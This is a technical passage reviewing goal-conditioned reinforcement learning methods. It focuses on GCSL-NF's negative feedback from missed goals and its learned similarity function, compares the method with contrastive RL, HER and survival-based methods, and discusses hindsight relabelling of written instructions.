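*Stabilizing Contrastive RL* (2023) defines a negative as a future state of an arbitrary state and action, so it may still be a state the agent could have reached. In the corridor, cell 4 can be a negative for a step right from cell 3 because another trajectory passed through cell 4. The critic learns from how often each state appears as a positive and as a negative, so a single negative carries little information.

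Some negatives are also too easy to recognise. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the walls stay the same throughout a trajectory. A critic can therefore recognise a state from another trajectory by its walls, without learning anything about how the boxes moved. *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning* (2025) adds negatives from the same trajectory, which share its walls, and reports that their proportion was critical to performance.

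Neither kind of negative uses the commanded goal. Changing the commanded goal in the record of the failed corridor attempt from cell 10 to cell −6 would leave the critic's training pairs the same. If no attempt has reached cell 10, that cell appears in none of the pairs, so its score depends entirely on how the networks generalize.

Even when the data include the goal, the critic cannot distinguish an action that failed to reach it from one that the agent never tried for that purpose. Suppose the agent went through a door ten times and never reached g. The critic gives the door the same score whether the agent was looking for g each time or heading elsewhere, even though the second case is much weaker evidence that the door doesn't lead to g.

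This missing information is not always necessary. Contrastive RL recovered from the corrupted policy without it in the test described earlier. Generalization may have lowered the scores of the habitual actions, as in the single-goal experiments, though the recovery test drew its goals from the whole map. A more direct approach is to keep the commanded goal in the training data and estimate how far from it each attempt ended.

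## Negative feedback from the goal that was missed

Like GCSL, Zhang and colleagues' method, GCSL-NF, treats the agent's actions in each attempt as good choices for reaching the states they led to. It also keeps the commanded goal in the record and rates the same actions by how close to that goal the attempt ended. A second network learns the measure of closeness from the agent's own trajectories, so no designer has to supply it.

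### The algorithm

GCSL's network outputs a probability for each action, and these must add up to 1. The GCSL-NF network instead gives each action its own score, p(s,a,g), between 0 and 1. The score estimates the chance that an attempt which takes action a in state s will end near goal g, so all the actions in a state can have high scores, or all of them low ones. Training repeats six steps:

1. Draw a commanded goal from a fixed, uniform distribution.
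2. Run an attempt, always taking the action with the highest score for that goal.
3. Store the trajectory together with its commanded goal.
4. Draw relabelled examples from the buffer, in which each action has a later state of its trajectory as its goal, and compute the positive loss.
5. Draw examples that keep their commanded goal, rate how close the final state of each attempt is to that goal, and compute the commanded-goal loss.
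6. Adjust the score network to reduce the sum of the two losses, then update the network that measures closeness.

Both losses use the binary cross-entropy H(x,y) = −y log x − (1 − y) log(1 − x), which is smallest when the score x equals the target y. The positive loss is the average over relabelled examples (s,a,g′) of

H( p(s,a,g′), 1 ) + α Σ_b H( p(s,b,g′), 0 )

where b ranges over all the actions, including the recorded one. The first term raises the score of the recorded action, and the second pulls every score down a little, with α = 0.2. The commanded-goal loss is the average of

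γ^(T−t) H( p(s_t,a_t,g), sim(s_T,g) )

where g is the commanded goal, s_T is the final state and sim is the similarity function, the learned measure of closeness. Because the program works out the similarity afresh each time it draws an example, its verdict on an old attempt changes as the similarity function improves.

The factor γ^(T−t) gives less weight to actions taken long before the end. Unlike the discount in a Q-value, it does not change the target. An agent that reaches the goal early and waits there gets no higher a target than one that reaches it at the last step, and an agent that passes through the goal and leaves may get a low target.

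A 50-step attempt produces 50 examples with the commanded goal and more than 1,200 relabelled ones. The program averages the two losses separately and gives them equal weight, so each example with a commanded goal counts about 25 times as much as a relabelled one.

### What the positive loss learns

Suppose an action makes up a share q of the relabelled examples for some state and goal. The part of the positive loss that involves its score p is −q log p − α log(1 − p), and setting the derivative to zero gives

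p = q / (q + α)

An action that accounts for every example therefore scores 1/1.2 = 0.83. In the corridor described earlier, about 82% of the random agent's examples for cell 1 and goal 4 were steps right, so stepping right would score 0.80 and stepping left 0.47. Without the α term, both scores would be 1, and the agent could not tell a usual route from a rare one.

A larger share always means a higher score, so an agent that takes the highest-scoring action chooses the same action as a perfectly trained greedy GCSL agent. With the positive loss alone, the agent's choice therefore still depends, as in GCSL, on how common each action was in the pooled data. Any improvement must come from the other loss.

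### One update

The corridor agent with a habit of stepping right has cell −6 as its commanded goal, but it walks right for ten steps and ends on cell 10. Suppose stepping right from cell 0 has a score of 0.8 for goal −6, and the similarity between cell 10 and cell −6 is 0.05.

The network computes each score by mapping an unbounded number, the *logit*, into the range from 0 to 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logit is the score minus the target, here 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75. Training moves against the gradient, so the logit falls. With a learning rate of 1 and the discount left out, the logit drops from 1.39 to 0.64, which lowers the score to 0.65. A second failure of the same kind lowers the score to 0.51. If stepping left has a score of 0.6, the agent now tries that instead.

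The same step right is also a relabelled example for goal 10. If its score for that goal is 0.5, the gradient is (0.5 − 1) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.4, so the score rises. So one recorded step becomes less likely for the goal the agent missed and more likely for the place it reached.

GCSL had no examples to learn from for cell −6. The commanded-goal loss supplies one for this combination of state, action and goal, even without a successful attempt.

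Negative feedback also explains how an agent that never acts at random can explore. Zhang and colleagues run GCSL-NF greedily from the first attempt, without GCSL's random warm-up. An untrained network's scores start near 0.5. Repeated failure pushes the scores of the actions the agent keeps taking towards zero, until an untried action has the highest score. This is consistent with the recovery from a corrupted policy described earlier. But the network shares its weights across actions, so the scores of untried actions can fall as well, and the agent may not try them all.

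The correction stops when the score equals the similarity, because the gradient is then zero. Lowering the log-probability of a bad action would have no stopping point, because the logarithm has no lower bound. A related problem occurs in preference optimisation, which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both* separates positive from negative feedback in that setting, and lists stable learning from negative feedback alone as one of its main contributions.

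### When the correction outweighs a common action

Whether negative feedback corrects the averaging fault depends on where the training examples of the common action come from. Two earlier cases show this, assuming that every training example has equal weight and that the similarity is 1 if the agent reaches the goal and 0 otherwise.

In the first, the agent is always told to reach G. It tries the risky jump 100 times and the safe route 10 times, and each reaches G ten times. With the positive loss alone, both score 0.71. The commanded-goal loss also counts the 90 jumps that ended in the pit, which changes the scores to 0.18 for the jump and 0.83 for the safe route. The agent then correctly chooses the safe route, even though it tried the jump ten times as often.

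In the two-action example, action 2 is the better choice for goal G2, but G2 is the commanded goal in only 10% of attempts. Most arrivals at G2 come from attempts at G1 in which the agent took action 1 and missed.

| Loss | Score of action 1 for G2 | Score of action 2 for G2 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive loss only | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Both losses, first round | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Both losses, second round, old data kept | 0.78 | 0.54 |

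The agent switches to action 1 after the first round and does not switch back. Its failures at G2 lower the score of action 1, but they are too few to offset the misses from the other goal, which keep raising it. GCSL-NF therefore corrects actions that fail often for the goal the agent was pursuing. When one goal is rare and another is common, misses from the common goal can still outweigh failures at the rare one, which would not happen with normalised OCBC. Zhang and colleagues draw their goals uniformly, which makes this imbalance less likely in their experiments.

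### Continuous actions

For continuous actions, Zhang and colleagues borrow DDPG's actor and critic, with the score network as the critic. Since the α term can no longer cover every action, it lowers only the score of the action that the actor currently proposes. The commanded-goal loss does not change. The actor trains to maximize

p(s, actor(s,s′), s′)

for pairs of states s and s′ from the replay buffer.

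The critic is trained to lower the score of whatever action the actor outputs, while the actor is trained to output actions with higher scores. If the actor always outputs the recorded action, the score settles at 0.83, as before.

In this formula, the actor is trained on goals taken from states the agent has visited. A correction for a commanded goal the agent has never reached changes the critic directly, but it affects the actor only through what the networks generalise from one goal to another. Negative feedback therefore affects the agent's behaviour less directly than it does with discrete actions, where the agent chooses its action straight from the scores.

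### Learning which states are close

The similarity function sim(s,s′) estimates whether two states lie within a few steps of each other. It learns from three kinds of state pairs, with a threshold of n = 5 steps in the main experiments:

- Near pairs come from the same trajectory. The program picks a state and then a second one before or after it, favouring small gaps and never exceeding n steps.
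- Far pairs from the same trajectory are more than n steps apart.
- Far pairs from different trajectories combine any state of one with any state of another.

The gap in a near pair follows a triangular distribution, rounded to whole steps. With n = 5, the program pairs a state with itself 19% of the time and with a state one step away 32% of the time. The shares for gaps of two, three, four and five steps are 24%, 16%, 8% and 1%. The network maximizes the average of log sim over the near pairs, plus the average of log(1 − sim) over each kind of far pair. Its best possible output is

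sim(s,s′) = near / (near + far)

where "near" is how often the pair turns up as a near pair, and "far" adds up how often it turns up as either kind of far pair.

The result is therefore not quite a probability of being close, since it also depends on how often unrelated trajectories visit the same places. Suppose the agent always walks steadily along a corridor, visiting every cell equally often. Ignoring the ends, the ideal similarities are:

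| Cells apart | Corridor of 21 cells | Corridor of 1,000 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| 6 or more | 0 | 0 |

In the short corridor, even a perfect arrival gets a target of only 0.80, because states from different trajectories often coincide. In the long corridor, the function is almost a yes-or-no test of whether the agent ended within five steps of its goal, and barely distinguishes an exact arrival from a near miss. Precision has to come from the relabelled examples, whose goals are the exact states the agent reached.

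The number of steps between two visits can also be a poor measure of the distance between them. The corridor attempt described earlier started in cell 0 and returned there six steps later, so the program could use those two visits as a far pair even though they are the same place. Near pairs can ignore the direction of travel, because the program is equally likely to pick the second state from before or after the first. If a robot drops off a ledge, the foot of the ledge counts as close to the top, even if the robot cannot climb back. The robot would then get a high target for ending at the bottom when told to reach the top.

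### Other learned measures

Zhang and colleagues replaced their similarity function with two alternatives and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged. *SimCLR-TT* turns each state into a list of numbers, trains neighbouring states in a trajectory to have similar lists, and compares two lists by the angle between them. The *successor representation* predicts how often the agent will visit s′ after starting from s,

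M(s,s′) = E[ Σ_t γ^t 1(s_t = s′) ]

with later visits counting for less. It learns partly from its own estimates, as Q-learning does. The researchers rescaled it to give a similarity score.

They plotted each measure around fixed reference states. In a map of four rooms, their own function reflected the walls, so a spot just across a wall did not count as close. SimCLR-TT also reflected the walls but still responded to distant states. The successor representation captured the layout of the rooms but became less accurate near the walls. The differences were larger when the agent perceived a map through a laser range-finder, where only their own function still picked out the surrounding area well.

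All three measures failed to distinguish places that look alike. Two corners at opposite ends of a map can give nearly the same laser reading if their walls are similar, so an agent that ends in the wrong corner may get feedback that it nearly succeeded. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a memory of recent observations to the input, which would help if the routes to the two corners look different.

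One argument for using a local measure with this method, rather than one that covers the whole map, is that relabelling already teaches the agent about the routes it has taken. The drawback is that a local measure is equally low for goals ten and a hundred steps away.

The function also depends on how the agent that collected the data behaved. After five random steps in a corridor, an agent is typically about two cells from where it began, while one that walks straight is five cells away. After 25 steps, the distances are about five and 25 cells. A random agent's data should therefore give a smaller region of "close" states than a straight-walking agent's, and the difference should grow with n. The maps show this pattern. Functions trained on random and on optimal behaviour were nearly the same with n = 5 and clearly different with n = 25.

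Zhang and colleagues tested only two values of n, 5 and 25, and GCSL-NF's learning curves for the two were almost indistinguishable in both the four-room and the laser task. This is a little surprising, since 25 steps is half of an attempt in the laser task. The agent evidently does not need to judge precisely how badly it missed, at least in these environments.

### Distances that ignore failure

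Akella (2023), in *Distributional Distance Classifiers for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, studied *Monte Carlo distances*, which predict how many steps passed between two states in the recorded trajectories that contain both. A known hazard of learning closeness this way is that it leaves out every trajectory that never reached the second state.

In one of Akella's examples, an agent chooses between a risky jump and a safe two-step route, and a failed jump traps it permanently. The Monte Carlo distance is 1 for the jump and 2 for the safe route, however likely the jump is to fail, so an agent that minimizes distance jumps. But with a 10% chance of success, a reward of −1 for every step spent away from the goal and a discount of 0.99, the jump has an expected return of −90.1, compared with −1.99 for the safe route.

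These distances can also be inconsistent with one another. In a second example, an agent usually goes from state 1 to state 6 in three steps. It moves from state 1 to state 2 instead with probability 0.1, and from there it reaches state 6 in one step with probability 0.1. The distance from 1 to 6 is 2.99, although the distances from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 6 are both 1, because nearly all the attempts that reached state 6 took three steps.

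Akella's remedy is to estimate the probability of being at the goal after each number of steps, without requiring these probabilities to add up to 1. A goal that the agent will probably never reach then has a low probability at every step. In simulated goal-reaching tasks, this method had a good success rate on every task, while agents that used Monte Carlo distances failed on almost all of them.

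The hazard only partly affects GCSL-NF. Its similarity function classifies pairs of states, and it treats states from other trajectories as evidence that two states are not close. Suppose a jump from state A reaches G one time in ten, while a step from state B always does. A Monte Carlo distance is 1 for both. If G makes up 5% of all recorded states, the similarity to G is about 0.24 for A and 0.76 for B, so the failed jumps do lower A's score. If G makes up only 0.1% of them, as it might in a large environment, the similarities are 0.94 and 0.99, and an agent that ends at A gets nearly the maximum score.

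The score network is better protected because the commanded-goal loss uses the final state of every attempt, including those that ended in the trap. Akella points out that it is hard to find examples of goals that a policy cannot reach, since no number of failed attempts proves that a goal is unreachable. GCSL-NF does not require that proof, because it lowers an action's score based on attempts that used the action and ended somewhere other than the goal.

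### Is it a value function with a learned reward?

One could describe the commanded-goal loss as ordinary reinforcement learning in which sim(s_T,g) is a reward the agent receives at the end of its attempt. For a given state, action and goal, the score that minimizes the loss is the average of this reward over the recorded attempts, with actions near the end counting for more. Apart from that weighting, the score is a Monte Carlo estimate of a Q-value. The continuous version also trains an actor to maximize this score.

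Zhang and colleagues reply that the feedback is a supervised signal, not an external reward penalty, and that it comes from judging an experience against the goal the agent intended. They add that GCSL-NF uses the missed goal to correct the policy directly, whereas contrastive RL uses its comparisons to estimate a Q-value.

That reply shows where the signal comes from, but the objection's mathematical point about what the loss estimates still holds. The objection also matters in practice, because an agent can exploit errors in a learned reward, such as the confusion between corners that look alike.

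Unlike HER's Q-learning, the method never trains the score on the score's own estimates. This keeps errors from compounding from one step to the next, but it also means that the method, like plain cloning, cannot combine parts of different trajectories. If an attempt to reach cell 10 stops on cell 4, its actions get a target near zero, even if other attempts have gone from cell 4 to cell 10.

The positive loss also differs, since it imitates relabelled actions without evaluating them. A combined score is therefore a compromise between a Q-value and a measure of how common an action is, and does not estimate either accurately.

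The last concerns whose behaviour the score describes. The commanded-goal loss counts only attempts at g, so it avoids the mixture of goals that made contrastive RL undervalue the left-hand door in the earlier example. But its average still includes attempts by older versions of the policy. An action that once failed because the agent did not know how to continue will look worse than it is until newer attempts outnumber the old ones.

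### Blame for good actions

Every action in an attempt gets the same target, which depends only on where the attempt ended. Suppose the commanded goal is cell 10, and the agent takes four steps right and then six left. It ends on cell −2, far from the goal, so the four correct steps and the six wrong ones all get a target of zero.

The discount reduces this only slightly. Zhang and colleagues set γ to 0.99 for the methods they compared with GCSL-NF. At that value, the first step right would have a weight of 0.90 and the last step left a weight of 0.99. A smaller γ would separate them more, but choosing one would mean assuming that late actions are usually at fault. If an agent with 70 steps goes through the wrong door after five of them, that choice has a weight of 0.52, while a harmless last step in the wrong room has nearly twice as much.

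Averaging over many attempts is a better defence. If the agent steps right from cell 0 in 20 attempts to reach cell 10 and ends close by in five of them, the average target for that step is about 0.25. If it steps left in another 20 attempts and never ends close by, the average target for stepping left is about zero. The agent therefore prefers to step right, although three-quarters of its evidence about that step is negative. But this works only after some attempts have ended near the goal. Until then, negative feedback lowers the agent's estimates for all the actions it tries by about the same amount, which discourages those actions without showing which action would be better. The agent has to learn that from the relabelled examples. In the ablation by Zhang and colleagues, an agent that learned from negative feedback alone did improve, but slowly.

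Hejna and colleagues instead judge each step separately, using estimated distances. If the distances to cell 10 were accurate, the four steps to the right would get full weight and the six steps to the left much less, wherever the attempt ended. GCSL-NF cannot do this with its own similarity function, which gives cells 0 and 1 the same similarity to cell 10 because both are more than five steps away. Judging single steps requires distances that are accurate over long ranges. Hejna and colleagues also apply their weights only to relabelled goals, not to the goal that was missed.

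When a designer already knows which action was wrong, GCSL-NF has a simple way to use that knowledge. For an action that would take the agent into a forbidden area, Zhang and colleagues set the target to zero in both losses, overriding the similarity function and the usual target of 1. This attributes the failure to the responsible action, but requires someone to write the rule.

For ordinary failures, Zhang and colleagues concede that the feedback does not identify the cause. An attempt can fail because the agent chose badly, something disturbed it, its sensors missed relevant information, a motor failed or the goal was impossible to reach. GCSL-NF lowers the scores of the actions in all these cases. They write that telling the causes apart would take mechanisms GCSL-NF lacks, such as estimates of uncertainty or a way to diagnose failures.

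## How well negative feedback works in tests

GCSL-NF lowers an action's score regardless of why the attempt failed, so only experiments can show whether this does more good than harm. Zhang and colleagues compared the method with five others on simulated tasks, using five random seeds for each. They measured how far the agent's final state was from its commanded goal.

### Maps, walls and a puck

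In the first five tasks, the agent chooses among five actions at each step. The open map, from the corrupted-policy test, is 2 units wide, with steps of 0.05. A second map adds a round obstacle of radius 0.4 in the middle. The four-room map is 2.4 units wide, with gaps of 0.4 in its walls. In the laser task, the agent sees only 64 distance readings, and its goal is the set of readings from a certain position and direction. In the pushing task, a robot hand must push a square puck, 0.2 units wide, across a 1 × 1 area and then move itself to a separate target.

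These are the average final errors, where lower is better:

| Task | GCSL-NF | GCSL | Weighted GCSL | Contrastive RL | HER DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open map | 0.085 | 0.187 | 0.127 | 0.065 | 0.066 |
| Obstacle | 0.152 | 0.341 | 0.364 | 0.213 | 0.299 |
| Four rooms | 0.495 | 0.781 | 0.775 | 0.668 | 0.658 |
| Laser: position | 0.344 | 0.435 | 0.379 | 0.659 | 0.734 |
| Laser: direction | 0.555 | 0.749 | 0.654 | 1.227 | 1.597 |
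| Pushing: puck | 0.078 | 0.306 | 0.334 | 0.465 | 0.463 |
| Pushing: hand | 0.205 | 0.384 | 0.445 | 0.440 | 0.321 |

HER A2C, the fifth comparison method, did worse than GCSL-NF in every row. GCSL-NF had the lowest error everywhere except on the open map, where contrastive RL and HER DQN finished less than half a step closer to the goal. That gap and GCSL-NF's lead over weighted GCSL on position in the laser task are both smaller than the variation between GCSL-NF's runs.

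The most striking result is in the pushing task, where GCSL-NF left the puck within half its own width of the target. Contrastive RL and HER DQN achieved very little, since an untouched puck would end about 0.52 from its target on average. GCSL-NF placed the hand less accurately than the puck, perhaps because the hand can only go to its own target once it has finished pushing the puck.

GCSL-NF did not solve every task on which it came first. In the four-room map, its average error was 0.495, while an agent that never moved would end about 1.25 from its goal. An agent would also average 0.495 if it reached the goal exactly in about 60% of attempts and did no better than standing still in the rest.

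### Continuous control and the neglect of velocity

Four more tasks used continuous actions. In two of them, the agent drives a simple vehicle by accelerating and braking, and must stop at a certain position. The other two are standard robot-arm tasks, Fetch Reach and Fetch Push.

| Task | GCSL-NF | GCSL | Contrastive RL | HER with DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, open map: position | 0.043 | 0.037 | 0.173 | 0.133 |
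| Vehicle, open map: velocity | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.256 | 0.054 |
| Vehicle, four rooms: position | 0.387 | 1.267 | 0.296 | 0.457 |
| Vehicle, four rooms: velocity | 0.095 | 0.233 | 0.246 | 0.076 |
| Fetch Reach | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.035 | 0.079 |
| Fetch Push | 0.049 | 0.165 | 0.060 | 0.171 |

GCSL-NF's advantage is smaller on the Fetch tasks. GCSL learned Fetch Reach fastest and ended closest to the goal. This fits the design of GCSL-NF, whose similarity function can give a near miss almost the same target as an exact arrival. On Fetch Push, GCSL-NF and contrastive RL did about equally well, and both did far better than the other two methods.

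Contrastive RL ended closest to the goal position in the four-room task, but it was still moving when it got there. Its velocity error was the largest in both vehicle tasks. Zhang and colleagues trace this to its negative examples, which mostly come from other trajectories. If a goal consists of a position x and a velocity v, the ideal score splits into two parts:

log [ p(x|s,a) / p(x) ] + log [ p(v|x,s,a) / p(v|x) ]

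Trajectories pass through different places, so the first part accounts for most of the difference between them. If velocities vary in much the same way in every trajectory, the second part is close to zero, and the network can do well without using velocity. A perfect critic would still use it, because braking near the target makes the agent more likely to be stationary there. The network therefore probably ignores velocity because using it would do little to improve the training objective.

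GCSL-NF's similarity function compares states a few steps apart, and at that range velocity matters as much as position. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this local feedback can slow learning.

### Positive feedback, negative feedback or both

Zhang and colleagues ran an *ablation*, which removes parts of a method to find out what each contributes. They trained three versions of GCSL-NF on the obstacle map, all without initial random attempts. The version with only relabelled goals often got stuck, and the one with only commanded goals improved slowly because few of its early attempts succeeded. The full method did best. On this map, relabelling sped up learning, and the commanded goals helped the agent get out of bad habits.

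They also tracked how much of the total loss came from the commanded goals, and this share rose steadily during training. They interpret this to mean that the agent gradually masters imitation while the commanded goals keep it exploring.

The rising share is weak evidence for that interpretation, because the share can rise without any change in the commanded-goal loss. Suppose all five actions start with a score of 0.5. Without the discount, the positive loss is then 1.39 and the commanded-goal loss is 0.69, a third of the total. If the agent learns to predict its recorded actions perfectly, the positive loss falls to 0.54. The commanded-goal loss would then be 56% of the total, even if the agent had learned nothing about reaching the commanded goals. The performance of the three versions is better evidence that both signals matter, although it comes from a single map.

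### Noisy sensors and movements

Each step on the open map already includes a small random displacement. Zhang and colleagues also tested robustness by adding noise to the agent's observations and to its *actuators*, the parts that turn a chosen action into movement.

Sensor noise makes GCSL-NF less accurate at judging where an attempt ended. In the earlier corridor example of the similarity function, an error of two cells would lower the target for a perfect arrival only from 0.80 to 0.72, but an error of five cells would lower it to 0.10. Actuator noise brings back the problem of lucky outcomes, although the commanded-goal loss partly offsets this by counting the unlucky attempts too.

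Zhang and colleagues describe all their robustness tests as controlled simulations and do not treat them as evidence that the method would work on real hardware.

### A danger zone and a required waypoint

In two further tests, the agent had to follow a rule on the way to its goal. In one, it was not allowed to enter part of the map, and in the other, it had to pass through a certain place first.

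The danger-zone rule applies to single actions, setting the target to zero in both losses for any action that would take the agent into the zone. Both losses need this change because an agent that crosses the zone does reach the far side, so relabelling would otherwise mark the crossing as a good way to get there. If the two losses had equal weight and always had conflicting targets for such an action, its score would settle at 1/2.2 = 0.45 instead of tending to zero, as it does when both targets are zero.

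The waypoint rule applies to the whole attempt. A step can be wrong before the agent visits the waypoint and correct afterwards, so no single action can be forbidden in every case. Zhang and colleagues filter the relabelled examples so that a route that breaks the rule is not used as a positive example of how to reach the places it visited. This requires a program that can check the rule from the recorded trajectory. The agent also needs information about whether it has visited the waypoint, because its current position alone may not show this.

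Both mechanisms act on the training data, so after training the agent keeps only its learned scores. Zhang and colleagues report that it still respects the constraints when conditions change after training. This is plausible for an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action, since it has learned to give forbidden actions low scores. But if it kept learning without the rule, any accidental violation would enter the buffer as a successful route, and the agent could gradually stop avoiding forbidden actions.

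The tests measure how often the agent broke the rules in simulation. They don't guarantee safety, because nothing in the method prevents a network from giving a forbidden action a high score in an unfamiliar state. Even rare errors add up. An agent that spends 20 steps beside the zone and chooses wrongly 1% of the time would enter it in 18% of attempts. The danger-zone rule also penalizes only the step that crosses the boundary. That may be enough for an agent that can stop at once, but a fast vehicle may have made its mistake several steps earlier. Zhang and colleagues say that real use would require hardware experiments, monitoring during operation and a formal safety analysis.

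### How fair was the comparison?

The HER baselines were probably weaker than they could have been, because HER usually works better with a sparse reward. HER DQN instead received minus the straight-line distance to the goal at every step, and HER A2C received 1/(1 + distance).

A reward based on straight-line distance can also steer the agent into a wall. HER DQN was still the best of the rival methods in the four-room map. But in the laser task, where the reward depended on differences between readings, its directional error was 1.597. If the unit is radians, choosing directions at random would give an average error of about 1.57.

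Limited exploration also handicapped HER DQN. It almost never acted at random, and without negative feedback, only its misleading reward could lead it to try other actions. HER A2C explored more, but A2C is meant to learn from data collected by its current policy, and the training rule Zhang and colleagues give for it doesn't correct for old or relabelled attempts.

The failure of HER with DDPG on Fetch Push is suspicious too, since the same combination learned a similar pushing task almost perfectly in 2017. GCSL was also at a disadvantage in the continuous tasks, because Zhang and colleagues extended it to them by *regression*, which trains the policy to output a single action close to the recorded ones. If half the recorded routes go left around a wall and half go right, the average action may lead straight into the wall. Ghosh and colleagues had avoided this problem by letting GCSL choose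 from a grid of actions.

Zhang and colleagues did not test some relevant competitors, including normalised OCBC, which they discuss. They also drew goals uniformly, so they did not test one rare goal alongside one common one, a case where GCSL-NF should struggle. Their networks had only two hidden layers, while the strongest contrastive agents now use dozens.

The comparisons with GCSL and weighted GCSL on the discrete tasks are the most convincing, because those methods also learn from relabelled attempts and started with 200 random attempts, which GCSL-NF did not have. Five seeds are enough to establish the large differences, such as the one in pushing, but not the small ones.

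Zhang and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They say that reward-based and supervised methods may respond differently to the same amount of tuning, and that their claims concern consistent patterns, not the statistical significance of small differences. Final distance does not show whether the agent took an efficient or safe route. They also warn that the results may not carry over to complex robotic manipulation, camera images, real hardware, changing environments or work near people. The method does not yet handle goals with several competing aims or vague instructions that no program can check.

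As of early December 2026, there appears to be no independent replication. Four of the same researchers have since published *Hierarchical Goal Abstractions via Learned Subset Relations*, a paper on representing goals so that agents can pursue both specific and more abstract ones. It does not retest negative feedback.

### Learning from falls and collisions

Other groups use failed attempts differently, often with much larger networks. In *Arrive and Survive*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied tasks where a failure, such as a fall or collision, ends the attempt. Contrastive RL draws its positive examples from the states before the failure and gives a short trajectory as much total weight as a long one. An action that reaches the goal just before a fall can therefore look as good as one that reaches it safely.

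Li and colleagues correct this with the *survival mass*, the share of the discounted future that remains before the failure. If L steps remain, it is

Z = 1 − γ^L

With γ = 0.99, a robot that falls after 10 more steps has a survival mass Z of 0.10, and one that stays up for 200 has 0.87. Safe-CRL adds log Z to the score of each action. If the actions leading to these two outcomes had equal scores before, the safer one now leads by 2.2. The method also gives short trajectories less weight when it trains the critic. A small extra network learns to predict Z only from whether the attempt survived to a randomly chosen future step.

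On 12 simulated tasks, Safe-CRL spent more time at the goal than ordinary contrastive RL with networks of the same depth. These are three of the larger gains, in steps out of 1,000:

| Task | Contrastive RL | Safe-CRL |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot: reach a position | 277 | 684 |
| Humanoid: reach a position | 22 | 266 |
| Humanoid: large course with pitfalls | 8 | 474 |

Li and colleagues had made falls more likely by reducing the ground's friction, so these tasks suit their correction. In five of the 12 tasks, the agent reached its goal in a smaller share of attempts than before, although it stayed there longer on average. Nearly all of the benefit came from adding log Z. In a test with 16-layer networks, that change alone raised the humanoid's time at the goal from 14 steps to 289, while reweighting the critic's examples alone raised it to 28.

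Safe-CRL and GCSL-NF learn from different failures. A robot that walks safely to the wrong place gets negative feedback from GCSL-NF but none from Safe-CRL. Safe-CRL's survival mass covers the whole future, so it also counts against the steps that led up to a fall, which GCSL-NF's danger-zone rule does not do.

### Treating a miss as "not yet"

An attempt can also miss its goal because it ran out of time. *Survival analysis*, a branch of statistics first used to study how long patients live, has a standard way to handle this. If a patient is still alive when a study ends, the observation is *censored*, meaning researchers know that the patient outlived the study but not when death will occur. *SVL* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Schramm and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the time an agent takes to reach a goal. Survival RL, the rival to very deep contrastive networks mentioned earlier, extends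 it to agents that collect their own data.

Its critic estimates h(t), the probability that the agent reaches the goal at step t if it has not done so already. An attempt that runs for c steps without reaching the goal adds this to the quantity that training maximizes:

Σ log(1 − h(t)), summed over the steps up to c

This lowers the estimated chance of arrival at each of those steps but gives no information about later ones. Suppose the corridor agent heads for cell 10 and has only reached cell 4 when its ten steps run out. GCSL-NF gives its actions a target near zero, although the agent may have just needed more time. Survival RL records only that the agent did not arrive within ten steps.

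Survival RL, however, treats the commanded goal like any other. About 85% of the goals used to train its critic come from the same trajectory, and 10% are random. Missing a goal therefore counts in the same way whether or not the agent was trying to reach it.

In its original form, the method trained a humanoid to reach its goal in every attempt, but the humanoid threw itself at the target and fell over. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues then counted an attempt as an arrival only if the humanoid matched the goal for 32 steps in a row. Under this rule, it learned to slow down and balance, and with 32-layer networks it spent nearly 600 of 1,000 steps at the goal.

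### Failed attempts in pretrained robots and language agents

Researchers also use failures to improve robots that have already learned from large datasets. *Online Evolution Strategy for Flow-Matching VLA Policies via Self-Supervised Trajectory Distribution Optimization* (2026) adjusts a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. It scores successful attempts 1 and failed ones −1, then moves the policy towards the successes and away from the failures. This is more direct than GCSL-NF but cruder, since a near miss counts the same as a complete failure. It also needs a signal showing whether the robot succeeded. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* uses negative demonstrations more indirectly, combining them with positive ones to learn the pessimistic model described earlier.

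Relabelling without negative feedback can work very well when the robot already has useful skills. In *Act2Goal* (2025), a pretrained robot policy improved over about three rounds of practice with HER, reaching up to eight times its original success rate in simulation. Training on failed attempts alone clearly helped, though training on all attempts worked best. A policy that already handles objects competently is less likely to develop the kind of habit GCSL-NF was designed to correct.

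The closest parallel to GCSL-NF's double use of each attempt is in *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025), where a language model reviews an attempt twice, once as a failure at its assigned task and once as a success at a task the agent did complete. The first review produces notes on what went wrong and the second on what to do, and the agent consults both in later attempts. Adding the relabelled successes raised the success rate on every benchmark tested. It also raised the share of successes among the reviewed attempts from half to about two-thirds, which left enough failures to keep the agent from becoming overconfident.

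## Relabelling when the goal is a written instruction

When the goal is a state, the new label is correct by construction, because the program copies it from the record of the attempt. With a written instruction, the record still shows where the robot and the objects went, but the program can't use an equality test to determine which sentence the robot fulfilled. A model has to write the new instruction, or at least check it, and its mistakes end up in the training data.

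### A cup on the wrong surface

Suppose a robot's instruction is "put the cup on the shelf", and the robot takes the cup from the counter and leaves it on the table. A model might relabel the attempt correctly, vaguely or falsely:

- "Put the cup on the table" is correct. It teaches the robot to grasp and place a cup, and links the words "cup" and "table" to the right things. Much of this also helps with the shelf.
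- "Move the cup" is true but vague. Knocking the cup over would fulfil it too, so the robot learns something about cups but nothing about where to put them.
- "Put the cup on the shelf" is false. It teaches the robot that leaving the cup on the table is the way to obey the original instruction.

False labels do the most harm when success is rare. If the robot fails in 95 of 100 attempts and the model mislabels 5% of those failures as successes, the robot imitates about five false examples along with the five true ones, so about half of its examples for that instruction are wrong.

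### An early version for language models

*The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) avoids the labelling problem by using questions with known answers. In its method, Hindsight Instruction Relabeling (HIR), the instruction is the goal and the language model's words are the actions. A script checks whether the model's answer is correct and replaces the instruction with one that the answer satisfies, so a wrong answer becomes a valid example for an instruction to give a wrong answer.

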